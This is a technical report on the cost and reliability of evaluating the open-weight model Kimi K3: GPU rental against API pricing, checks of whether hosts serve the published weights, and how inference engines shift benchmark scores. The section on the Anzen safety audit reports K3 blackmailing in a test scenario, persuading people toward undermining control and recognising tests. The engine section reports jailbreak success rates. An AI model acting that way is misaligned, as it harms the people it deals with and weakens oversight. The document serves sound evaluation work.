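Sixteen H200s rent for $73 an hour. To match K3's API price of $15 per million output tokens, they would have to produce about 4.9 million output tokens per hour, or 1,350 per second. In the report on Moonshot AI's page, they produced 147 per second while answering 54 requests at once. At that speed, a million output tokens cost about $138, nine times the API price. Speed was still rising with the number of requests when the test ended, so better settings would narrow the gap, but closing it would require a ninefold increase in speed.

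Output alone is a poor guide for agents because most of their tokens are input. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (Dubach, 2026) records a coding session in which K3 processed 13.64 million input tokens and generated 82,307 output tokens. The session cost $7.18, with 95% of the input billed at the cached rate. That averages $0.52 per million tokens, so the 16 H200s would have to process about 139 million tokens an hour to break even, or about ten such sessions an hour.

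They could not come close to that. The average request in Dubach's session contained about 119,000 tokens, so the GPUs would have room for two at a time. Even at 30 tokens per second, the speed they reached with four short requests, generating the session's output would take 46 minutes and cost $56.

The next table compares three jobs at the rental price of $73 an hour. The API costs for the first and last jobs cover output only, and the rental costs leave out loading, set-up and idle time.

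| Job | API cost | Time on 16 H200s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens | $45 | 5.7 hours | $414 |
| Dubach's coding session | $7.18 | At least 46 minutes | At least $56 |
| 132 million output tokens (the Artificial Analysis index) | $1,980 | 10 days | $18,200 |

API providers can charge so little because they keep better hardware busy. LMSYS reached 2,633 tokens per second per GPU, counting both input and output, on what appears to be a cluster of 32 GB300s. If a GB300 costs the same to rent as a B300 did on 28 November, that is $1.14 per million tokens, well below the API's $3 for new input. But keeping the cluster busy at that rate would take about 300 million tokens every hour, and an evaluator with 3,000 questions has far too few.

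Idle time makes renting worse for small evaluations. The real cost is:

cost per million tokens = hourly rent ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full speed × share of time in use)

If an evaluator rents the 16 H200s for a day to run the 3,000 questions, the GPUs are in use for less than a quarter of the time, and the bill is $1,750 instead of $414. Agents add more idle time because the model can't continue until each tool finishes, and there may not be enough memory to process other requests in the meantime. API customers don't pay for this idle time.

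The cost comparison may have shifted further in favour of APIs in late 2026. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price paid per token fell 39% in a month while GPU rents rose. If K3's output price fell by the same proportion, the break-even point would rise from 4.9 to 8 million tokens per hour. However, the average is weighted by use, so part of the fall may come from customers switching to cheaper models rather than from price cuts.

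On price alone, an evaluator with a small or medium-sized test of K3 should use an API. Renting makes sense for tests that need access to the weights, and it can also suit an evaluator with enough work to keep a well-tuned system busy for weeks.

### Setup labour and failed runs

These estimates assume that the model runs, but getting it to run can take several attempts. The user who ran K3 on H200s first tried vLLM, whose official set-up guide, *Kimi K3* (2026), marks the H200 as "verified". But according to the report on Moonshot AI's page, the weights took up 130 GB per GPU instead of the expected 98 GB, which left almost no room for text. Doubling the number of GPUs to 32 should have halved that figure, but it only fell to 127 GB.

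Another way of dividing the model among 32 GPUs reduced the weights to 47 GB per GPU, but the engine then crashed during start-up. One of the guide's recommended settings caused an error because it works only on newer GPUs. A faster method of loading the weights ran out of memory.

The user then switched to SGLang, whose H200 settings were still marked as unverified. It worked after the user told each machine which network card to use and stopped 16 processes from writing temporary files to the same shared folder. Both fixes are simple once known, and the user published the working scripts. vLLM's developers may have fixed its problems since, as the user's report dates from the first days after the weights came out.

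The report doesn't give the total time spent, so the cost of the failures is unknown. As a rough guide, the 32-GPU attempts would have cost $146 an hour at the September price. If an evaluator needed two full days to get 16 H200s working and kept them rented overnight, the rental would cost $3,500 before the first usable answer, plus two days of an engineer's pay.

Smaller delays also add to the cost. Loading K3 took 13 minutes, so every restart costs $16. Downloading the 1.56 TB of weights takes about 20 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection but three and a half hours over a 1-gigabit one, which adds $253 in rent if the GPUs sit idle. An evaluator can avoid most of this cost by copying the weights to rented storage before renting the GPUs, if the provider offers storage that the GPU machines can read quickly.

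Some failures only show up in the results. vLLM warns that a low score for K3 more often comes from a cut-off answer than a wrong one, because the model reasons at length before it replies. K3 also occasionally writes a tool request in a format that its own software can't read, so an agent run can fail even though the model chose the right action. An evaluator who discovers either problem after a full run has to pay for the GPUs again. If the problem goes unnoticed, the published score will be too low.

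Evaluators can therefore save money by debugging with a small model on cheaper hardware. Forty hours of preparing prompts, scoring code and logs costs about $130 on one H100, compared with $2,900 on 16 H200s. This won't reveal problems specific to K3, such as the memory bug in vLLM, but evaluators will have working test code when the expensive rental begins.

### The rental market in 2026

GPU prices usually fall as newer models come out, but in 2026 even older GPUs became more expensive. The price of the H100, which went on sale in 2022, rose 22% on Ornn in a month, from $2.69 to $3.28 on 7 September. 정 attributes this to companies that couldn't get enough of the newer chips. Ornn also found that the share of available A100s being rented rose from 74% on 1 March to 90% on 1 September, while the number on offer grew by 13%, so the number of free A100s fell by more than half.

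B200 prices may have risen even faster. Ornn put the B200 at $6.75 on 7 September, and EconoTimes gave $9.52 for 28 November. That would be a 41% increase in under three months, although the two figures may come from different methods.

Measures of GPU rental prices can differ even in the same week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed rentals, at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, with a median advertised price of $3.53 for that week. The index gives more weight to large rentals, so the two aren't directly comparable. A small evaluator with no bargaining power probably pays close to the advertised price. Renting 32 H100s would then cost about $113 an hour, but a budget based on the index would allow only about $88.

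Prices also depend on the type of provider. In a press release published by NewsBTC, *Hyperscalers List GPUs at Nearly 2× the GPU-Cloud Price, Fluence Research Finds* (2026), the computing marketplace Fluence reported that the largest cloud companies' list prices in November were almost twice those of specialist GPU clouds. Fluence has an interest in making the large clouds look expensive, but such a gap would hurt university groups that can only buy from an approved supplier.

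Long contracts bring large discounts that few evaluators can use. Ornn's August estimates put the hourly price of an H200 at 80% of the one-month contract price on a one-year contract and 51% on a three-year contract. These are analysts' estimates, not offers. At those prices, a one-year contract saves money only if the evaluator would otherwise rent the GPUs for more than 80% of the year. Someone who tests a few models for a week each would spend much less without one.

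Renting is less useful for short tests if the right machines aren't available by the hour. A one-day test on 16 H200s costs $1,750 at the September price, but about $52,500 if the provider requires a one-month rental.

#### Machines with fast connections

Running K3 well on two H200 machines requires a fast network between them, because the GPUs have to combine their results in every layer. vLLM's set-up for two machines requires InfiniBand, a very fast type of network. The user's 16 H200s generated about 17 tokens per second for a single request, or one every 60 milliseconds. If a slower network added just one millisecond to each of K3's 93 layers, each token would take about 153 milliseconds and the speed would drop to about 6.5 tokens per second.

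The price gap between GPUs with fast connections and those without seems to be widening. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (7 December 2026), Elon Musk says that rents are rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections and falling for smaller ones that don't need them. Gavin Baker, an investor, says that companies want at least 1,024 connected GPUs and can't find enough, even at a premium. Both have a financial interest in strong demand, since Musk's company SpaceX rents out GPUs and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia.

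Evaluators of K3 fall between these two groups. They need few GPUs, but they also need a fast network unless they choose a single B300 machine. It isn't clear whether prices for small sets of networked GPUs are rising or falling. Evaluators of models that fit on one GPU are more likely to benefit from the falling prices.

#### Interruptible rental

Interruptible rental is the most obvious way to save money. Spheron's price of $6.74 for a B300 on 12 November was 38% below the $10.85 EconoTimes reported two weeks later. The saving depends on how much work the evaluator loses when the owner takes a machine back.

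Suppose each machine runs for an average of 48 hours before an interruption, and interruptions are random and independent. A model running on eight B300s needs only one machine, so a six-hour agent run has an 88% chance of finishing (e^(−6/48)). If the model runs on 32 H100s in four machines, an interruption to any one machine stops it. The average time between interruptions drops to 12 hours, and the chance of finishing falls to 61% (e^(−6/12)).

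Interruptions hardly matter for short questions, because the evaluator loses only the answers in progress and the time it takes to reload the model, about 13 minutes. For long agent runs, lost attempts could cancel out the discount unless the scaffold saves its progress. Dropping the interrupted runs from the results would also bias the score, since longer runs are more likely to be interrupted and tend to involve harder tasks.

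#### Signs of a surplus in late November

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported in late November that a sudden surplus had left sellers with unsold servers. Its follow-up, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, cites brokers who say some AI start-ups had committed to more capacity than they needed.

The published prices only partly agree. In the week to 28 November, the B300's price fell 5.7%, but the B200's rose 4.7%, and EconoTimes reports gains for the H100 and H200. Odds on the betting site Macro Markets implied a 67% chance that the H200 would average more than $6.00 per GPU-hour in December. Betting odds are weak evidence, but at $6.00 the two H200 machines would cost $96 an hour, or about $16,100 a week, roughly a third more than in September.

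A surplus could help evaluators even if average prices don't fall. Start-ups with unused servers may accept short rentals that a cloud company would turn down. But they may also offer less technical support and want their servers back at short notice.

### How the market affects the timing of tests

No study seems to have tracked evaluators renting GPUs, so the rental market's effect on when they can test a new model can only be inferred. vLLM and SGLang supported Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, and the report of it running on 16 H200s dates from about a day later. An expert with access to the hardware could therefore have started testing K3 almost at once.

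Most evaluators would probably take longer. In the first days after a release, hosting companies want the same machines and the software still has serious bugs. Waiting a few weeks could save more money than any likely change in rental prices, because it gives other people time to find those bugs and publish working settings. At the September price, a 5% fall in rent saves about $600 a week on 16 H200s, while avoiding two days of failed attempts saves $3,500.

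But people are already using and adapting the model during those weeks. Organisations that own suitable hardware or have a long contract can test it then, and the rest will mostly have to use an API. Tests of the model's behaviour are therefore likely to appear first, and independent work on its activations or on modified versions may follow weeks later.

An evaluator could reserve machines for the announced release date, but would have to pay for them during any delay. If Moonshot had published the weights three days late, 16 idle H200s would have cost about $5,250 at the September price.

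## Whether a hosted API serves the published model

Few evaluators can rent 16 GPUs in the weeks after a large model comes out, so most early tests go through a hosted API. The host sells access under the model's published name, and evaluators usually report their scores under the same name. Using that name is fair only if the host runs the published weights as the developer intended.

A hosted service combines a model's fixed weights with software, settings and rules that the host can change at any time. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, define such a service by its model version, host, request format, context length, price, speed, reliability and date. An API score measures the whole service, so it is good evidence about the weights only if the rest of the service does not change the model's behaviour.

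### What a host can change

A host can quantize the model, accept only shorter prompts or filter the traffic. It also chooses the template that turns a conversation into tokens, and a mistake there can stop the model from using tools properly. Some hosts cut answers off sooner than the developer does. If the evaluator leaves out a setting such as temperature, which controls how randomly the engine picks among likely tokens, the host applies its own default. The host can also change any of this, or replace the model, without telling its customers. The inference engine can affect results too, but evaluators who rent GPUs face the same problem.

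Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through many hosts in late 2025, four times each, with everything else held constant. It concluded that the choice of host was the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers before the model had reached its token limit. gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens per answer to be tested properly, but a few hosts allowed fewer. The reasoning setting did not reach Amazon's Bedrock service through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

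Hosts also served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably less well than the older Qwen3. This is a problem for safety evaluators, who most want to test new models. The researchers counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries, so an evaluator who retries until every question is answered would see smaller differences. OpenRouter donated the credits for the tests.

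### How far scores differ between hosts

The model with the most published comparisons is gpt-oss-120b. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran it on the 2025 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, 32 times through each host with reasoning set to high. Willison's *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025) records the median scores when they first appeared and again on 20 August.

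| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of open models, which probably explains its score. Azure's problem was a bug. A Microsoft employee explained that the service had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting and treated every request as medium effort. Anyone who tested the model through Azure before the fix would have gotten results that nobody could reproduce a week later.

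*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 78 endpoints, where an endpoint is one version of a model sold by one host. The 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120b scored from 80.5% to 86.2% on a coding test and from 41.5% to 51.0% on AIME. The AIME scores differ by 9.5 points, or about three questions on a 30-question exam. The paper's discussion of the results also gives 9.5 points as the largest gap, but its abstract and introduction give 12.5.

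The same study measured how closely each endpoint's token probabilities matched a reference on 1,024 prompts:

fidelity = 100 × (1 − KL / Z)

KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and Z is a scaling constant. Thirteen endpoints that used 16-bit weights averaged 99.7. Six endpoints that used 8-bit weights, or that their hosts sold as faster "Turbo" versions, averaged 92.1 and scored about 9 points lower on AIME.

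This is reasonable evidence that 8-bit versions of a model can do worse on hard mathematics. The hosts had labelled these endpoints themselves, so it doesn't show that hosts hide quantization. The reference was an endpoint run by the chip company Cerebras, not weights that Gao and colleagues had loaded themselves. OpenAI published most of gpt-oss-120b's weights at about 4 bits, so a 16-bit endpoint isn't automatically closer to the original. The best AIME score, 51.0%, is also far below the 93.3% that most hosts reached in the August 2025 test, which suggests that the two tests used different settings. The appendix names 24 endpoints for the group of 19, which is another reason not to rely on any single figure.

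Li and colleagues compared hosts more broadly, using records from the last quarter of 2025. Most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's price for popular models, but speed, context length and reliability varied much more. Some hosts were slow on fewer than 0.3% of requests and others on nearly 5%. In their test of 18 hosts, an average of 12.2 supported each model through OpenAI's request format and only 3.6 through Anthropic's.

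Their most useful finding for evaluators is that some hosts reported failed requests with HTTP status 200, the code for success, and an empty reply. An evaluation harness that checks only the status code would record the empty reply as the model's answer, and a scoring program might then count it as a refusal.

The records came from AI Ping, a service that routes customers' requests among hosts, and several of the researchers work for it, a conflict of interest they disclose. A routing company benefits if hosts differ, so independent confirmation would be useful. The researchers did not test, or claim to test, whether different hosts' outputs came from the same model.

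### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, were the first to set out this question as a formal statistical test. Their method compares answers from an API with answers from a trusted copy of the published weights:

1. The evaluator chooses a set of prompts. The standard test used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens.
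2. The evaluator runs the published weights and collects ten answers to each prompt, 250 in total.
3. The evaluator collects 250 answers from the API with the same prompts and settings.
4. A program calculates whether answers within each set resemble each other more than they resemble answers in the other set.
5. The program works out how large that difference could be by chance. If the real difference is too large for chance, the evaluator concludes that the API is serving something else.

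To compare two answers to the same prompt, the program counts the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates:

D = average match within the trusted set + average match within the API set − 2 × average match between the sets

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 places on average, and so do two answers from the API. If both run the same model, an answer from the trusted copy and one from the API will also match in about 12 places, and D will be about 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If an answer from each matches in only 9 places on average, D will be about 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. Statisticians call a rescaled version of D the maximum mean discrepancy.

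To find out whether 6 is large, the program can mix the two sets of answers, divide them at random into two new sets and calculate D again. If it does this 1,000 times and only three random divisions give a D of 6 or more, the probability of such a result by chance is about 0.3%.

The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected quantized and watermarked versions a median of 77.4% of the time, so a host that passes may still have quantized the model. The test detected a substituted model every time when the two models were unrelated, but distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time.

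"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests, run in the summer of 2024, of 31 endpoints from nine hosts for four of Meta's Llama models. To be fair to the hosts, the tests flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both a full-precision and a 16-bit copy of the model. They flagged 11 of the 31. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per endpoint, about 0.3 flags would be expected by chance.

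Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The researchers did not share the results with any host before publication.

A flag doesn't identify the cause or show that the model is worse. On a coding benchmark, endpoints further apart by this measure tended to differ more in accuracy, but the link was only moderate (R² = 0.39). The test also doesn't measure refusals if every prompt comes from Wikipedia. Evaluators can use their own prompts, so those studying safeguards could include harmful requests, which would probably also reveal a provider's filter.

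### Who pays for the trusted copy

Each of these audits cost less than $1 in API fees, but that excludes the cost of running the trusted copy. Llama 3 8B runs on one ordinary GPU. For Kimi K3, 250 answers of 50 tokens each would cost about $0.19 through Moonshot's API. Generating them on 16 H200s would take less than a minute and a half, so renting the GPUs for an hour, at $73, would be enough if everything worked the first time. Failed attempts to set up the model could cost far more.

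The trusted copy also has to work correctly. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a first attempt to run Kimi K2 on the vLLM engine gave very different tool-calling results from Moonshot's own API. An evaluator who used such a copy as the reference could wrongly accuse a host of serving the model incorrectly.

Someone with a working copy of K3 might as well run a small evaluation on it and skip the API. For larger jobs, checking the API and then using it can cost less. The 3,000 answers in the earlier example cost $414 on rented GPUs, compared with $163 through the API, of which $118 is for an hour's GPU rental to check the API and $45 is for collecting the answers.

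Evaluators could also share the cost. Gao, Liang and Guestrin published a million answers from five models, and a similar collection for each important new model would let anyone test its hosts for the price of the API calls. However, a dishonest host could recognise the published prompts and use the real model only for those. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compares detection methods against this trick and others, such as sending only some requests to a cheaper model.

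Random mixing is hard to detect because D depends on the square of the share of substituted answers. If a host sends half of its requests to another model, D falls to a quarter of its value under full substitution, and if it sends 10%, to a hundredth. An evaluator would need many more samples to notice, although the effect on most scores would also be small.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that is harder to evade. It sends each prompt to the API only once and uses ordinary questions, so its traffic looks like any other customer's. The evaluator ranks each reply among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the API serves the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly. The test reduces API calls but still requires the trusted copy.

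Most documented cases of poor service have come from bugs, wrong settings or compression the host advertised. Deliberate cheating is possible, but an evaluator with little time should look for ordinary mistakes first.

### Detecting changes without the weights

An evaluator who can't afford a trusted copy of the model can still find out whether the service changed during the test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each time, they requested one token of output and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The probabilities vary slightly from request to request, so the researchers compared daily averages and looked for sudden jumps.

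They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked some hosts about earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. However, the checks need token probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned them.

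A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text an API returns. It searches for prompts where the model's two most likely first words are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, repeated requests return a mixture of the two words, but after even a tiny change to the model, they usually all return the same word. Three requests for each of five such prompts are enough for a check, and hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint.

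The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public change log confirms one. On 29 January the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. An evaluator halfway through a test at the time would have combined results from both models in one score.

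Eight changes among 53 endpoints is 15%. The earlier study found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about 5% over 23 days. There is therefore very roughly a 5% to 15% chance that the service will change during a three-week evaluation. The checks cost so little that there is hardly any reason to skip them. But they can't show that a host serves the published weights, because a host that has used the wrong model from the start will look stable.

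### Developers' checks of their hosts

Developers can provide the trusted copy themselves. Moonshot released a test for Kimi K2 hosts in 2025 because performance was inconsistent between them and customers had no easy way to check, as it explained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the evaluator sends Moonshot's test prompts to a host, then compares the replies with Moonshot's published results to see whether the model calls tools at the same points and in the correct format. The evaluator pays only for the host's API.

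Moonshot published a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that differences between the company's own API and other hosts were "widespread". Wrong decoding settings, such as temperature, had caused a significant portion of the problems users reported. The new checks therefore begin by testing whether a host rejects settings that K2 should not use. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* warns that a host that silently accepts them may produce worse answers.

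Further checks cover images, tool calls, coding and long mathematical answers, which can reveal quantization damage that short tests miss. Running all the checks took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs each, or about 240 GPU-hours. OpenAI also publishes a compatibility test for gpt-oss, according to Willison.

These tests are good at finding faulty set-ups, but they measure agreement with the developer's own service, so a high mark doesn't prove that Moonshot's API matches the published weights. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades. The Kimi checks don't measure refusals or other safety behaviour, so a host could pass them all and still use a filter that changes safety test results.

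### The Anzen audit of Kimi K3

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) is the clearest example of this problem. Anzen Research published it on 10 August, two weeks after the weights came out. Agarwal tested K3 on two hosted services. He used Moonshot's own service through OpenRouter, with reasoning on and Moonshot's filter active. He also used Together AI, which ran the official 4-bit weights with reasoning off and no filter.

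Each test was a single prompt and reply, without tools, using the host's default settings. GPT-5.4 was the main judge model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second. In the blackmail scenario, K3 plays a company's AI agent and has the chance to use compromising information against someone. Agarwal ran this scenario 100 times on each route. Other tests measured whether K3 stays honest when it has a reason to lie, whether it tries to persuade people of harmful ideas, and which requests it refuses.

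| Test | Moonshot, reasoning on, filter on | Together AI, reasoning off, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade, on undermining control | 7% | 95% |
| Attempts to persuade, on plainly harmful topics | 0% | 58% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refusals of unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |

The range for blackmail reflects two ways of grading the same runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between routes, since a difference as large as 4 in 100 versus 22 in 100 would occur less than once in a thousand times if the true rates were equal. Agarwal recorded blackmail in 13% of GPT-4o's runs in the same scenario, so K3 looked safer than GPT-4o on one route and more dangerous on the other. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 98%. On the Together route, K3 never did anything harmful in two other scenarios, which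 tested whether it would leak secrets or let someone die.

#### Empty answers that looked like refusals

Moonshot's filter explains most of the refusals of harmless requests. On Moonshot's service, more than half of the harmless prompts in the refusal test returned empty answers, which the scoring counted as refusals. Agarwal recognised the mistake, attributed the 70% refusal rate to the filter, and took the 4% rate from Together as the better estimate for the weights. An evaluator who tested only Moonshot's service might have reported that K3 was far too cautious.

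The audit found a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. A filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, and the model got about 336 of the other 516 right. Its score is 26.4% if blocked questions count as wrong and 65.1% if they are excluded. The higher figure is closer to what the model knows, but it may be inaccurate because the filter probably didn't block questions at random. Agarwal reports both figures, which is the best an evaluator can do without unfiltered access.

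#### What caused the blackmail gap?

The host, filter and reasoning mode all changed together, so the audit can't show which caused the difference. Reasoning may have helped K3 recognise the test and behave better. But K3's output described the scenario as a test in 91% of the blackmail runs on Together, and K3 still resorted to blackmail in 22–26% of those runs, so recognising the test did not always prevent blackmail.

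The filter may have removed some of the harmful messages. Agarwal read 100 runs by hand, apparently from the Moonshot route, and found that every one contained a statement by the model that it was being tested. This suggests the filter did not blank out whole runs, although it could have removed the final reply and left the reasoning. A third possibility is a difference in Together's prompt template or default settings.

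Another set of runs on Together, this time with reasoning on, would have helped Agarwal a lot in identifying the cause. If the blackmail rate had fallen to about 4%, reasoning would have been the likely cause. If it had stayed near 22%, the filter or the host would have been suspected. At 3,000 input and 3,000 output tokens per run, 100 runs would cost about $5.40 at Moonshot's prices. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that at launch Moonshot offered K3 only with reasoning on at its maximum, so the opposite test, with reasoning off on Moonshot's service, may not have been possible.

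This report comes from one auditor, and Moonshot had not responded to it when it came out. An appendix describes the 22–26% range as the spread between the two routes, but the results section describes it as two gradings of the Together runs. The question-by-question results for K3 on the knowledge tests are not public. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's API key during the work, although he found no sign that this affected any answers. The evidence that the filter distorted the refusal scores is strong because the blank replies are in the records. The blackmail gap is probably real too, but no one can attribute it to a filter, to reasoning or to Together AI until someone has varied them one at a time.

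### When an API is the right choice

For many tests, an API is still the sensible option. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 15 hosts for the model. The cheapest charges about $0.07 for an average task in the company's Intelligence Index, and the fastest finishes one in 0.9 minutes. At the lowest price, 500 tasks would cost $36, and the evaluator would not have to rent GPUs or debug an inference engine. The same $36 would rent a single H100 for 11 hours, part of which would go to setup.

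Testing through an API is also more relevant to some questions, because most people who use a very large open-weight model do so through an app or an API. An evaluator who wants to know how K3 behaves for Moonshot's customers should test it with Moonshot's filter and default settings, since testing the weights alone would give the wrong answer. The filter is irrelevant to what someone could do with the downloaded files, because that person won't have it. Both tests are useful, as long as the evaluator doesn't present a result for the service as a result for the weights.

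Automatic routing suits ordinary customers better than evaluators. Li and colleagues estimate that choosing a host for each request cut the cost of 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B by 37.8%. But an evaluator who uses a router may get answers from several versions of the model and won't be able to tell which version produced a failure. For evaluators, staying with one host is worth the slightly higher price.

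### What to record and check

A useful record allows someone else to work out exactly which service produced the score. It should include:

- the host, the exact name of the endpoint, any precision label such as FP8, and the date and time of each run
- every setting the evaluator sent, including the reasoning mode, and every setting left to the host
- the complete reply to each request, with its status code, the model name the host returned, the token count and the reason the answer stopped
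- the number of blank, blocked and truncated answers, kept separate from refusals and wrong answers

Before the main run, the evaluator can test the hosted model on a benchmark with a published score, as the International Network recommends. Sending 20 hard questions at low and high reasoning effort will show whether the effort setting works. If the answers are equally long, the host is probably ignoring the setting, as Azure did in 2025. A quick check for changes, run at the start and end of the evaluation, will catch most unannounced updates.

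Repeating part of the test on a second host, with everything else unchanged, is the best cheap protection against a filter or a faulty set-up. The number of runs required depends on the size of the difference the evaluator needs to detect. By the formula given earlier for comparing two rates, about 50 runs per host give an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 4% and 22%. Detecting a five-point drop from 50%, which quantization might cause, takes about 1,560 questions per host.

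Evaluators who can't afford a trusted copy of the model can still save ten answers from the API to each of 25 prompts. For Kimi K3, at 50 tokens per answer, this costs about 20 cents. Anyone who later runs the weights can compare the saved answers with those from their own copy, even if the host has since changed or withdrawn the service.

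## Reference tools and convenient tools

Evaluators who run the weights themselves avoid a host's hidden settings, but their own software can also change the score. Reference tools are the software that the model's developer or the benchmark's author specifies. Convenient tools are whatever the evaluator can run quickly and cheaply. Evaluators choose between the two separately for the engine, the prompt format and the harness.

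| Layer | Reference choice | Convenient choice | Gain from convenience | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | The engine the developer names, often Hugging Face's transformers library | vLLM, SGLang or Ollama | More answers per GPU-hour, or easier installation | Different rounding and hidden default settings |
| Prompt format | The developer's chat template and the benchmark's published wording | The engine's built-in template, or one wording for every model | No set-up for each model | Missing or doubled markers, or lost instructions |
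| Evaluation harness | The benchmark author's own code | A general harness that covers many benchmarks | One installation and one log format | Different prompts, scaffolds or scoring rules |

The prompt format matters because developers train a model with particular markers around each message. If a marker is missing or appears twice, the prompt no longer looks like the model's training data.

A harness can change the score even when the model's reply is the same. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with "A and C look plausible, but the answer is B." A scoring program that takes the first standalone capital letter records A, and one that takes the last records B. Other programs ignore the reply and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters.

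### One model on six engines

The most detailed evidence on engines comes from CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, and compared the results with those from transformers. They used four benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, GSM8K (school mathematics), SimpleQA Verified (factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

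The researchers kept everything else the same. Each engine loaded the same 16-bit weights on one H100, handled one request at a time and always picked the most likely token. They also applied each model's chat template themselves, so that the engines' own templates could not affect the results. They ran every combination with 12 random seeds.

The table shows the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest of the six scores.

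| Model | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K | SimpleQA Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.6 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The model scored 78.5% on transformers and 61.9% on Ollama, a gap of 16.6 points. Its final answers differed between the two engines on 27% of the GSM8K questions, or about 360 of 1,319. Repeating the test on Ollama would not have exposed the problem, because the score there was the same with all 12 seeds.

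The GPQA-Diamond gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because the test has only 198 questions and a 4-point gap is about eight of them. But the large GSM8K gap also appeared on a different type of GPU, where it was 17.2 points, and when the researchers sampled tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

Switching from transformers to another engine left the ranking of the five models unchanged in 19 of 20 comparisons (five engines on four benchmarks). The exception was GPQA-Diamond on LMDeploy, where Qwen3 4B and the DeepSeek model swapped places. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the models' scores were far apart. Two models within a few points of each other could easily swap.

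No engine was clearly best overall either. Transformers had the best average rank, but it was the sole winner in only seven of the 20 model-benchmark combinations, and its lead was not statistically clear.

The researchers also ran JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model. Llama 3.1 8B resisted nearly all of them on every engine. The success rate against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines, and was 51.8% on vLLM. A developer who promised to keep that rate below a fixed limit could pass on one engine and fail on another with the same weights.

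The study covered models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on a single GPU. How much the engine matters for a model the size of Kimi K3 is still unknown.

### Defaults that an evaluator can correct

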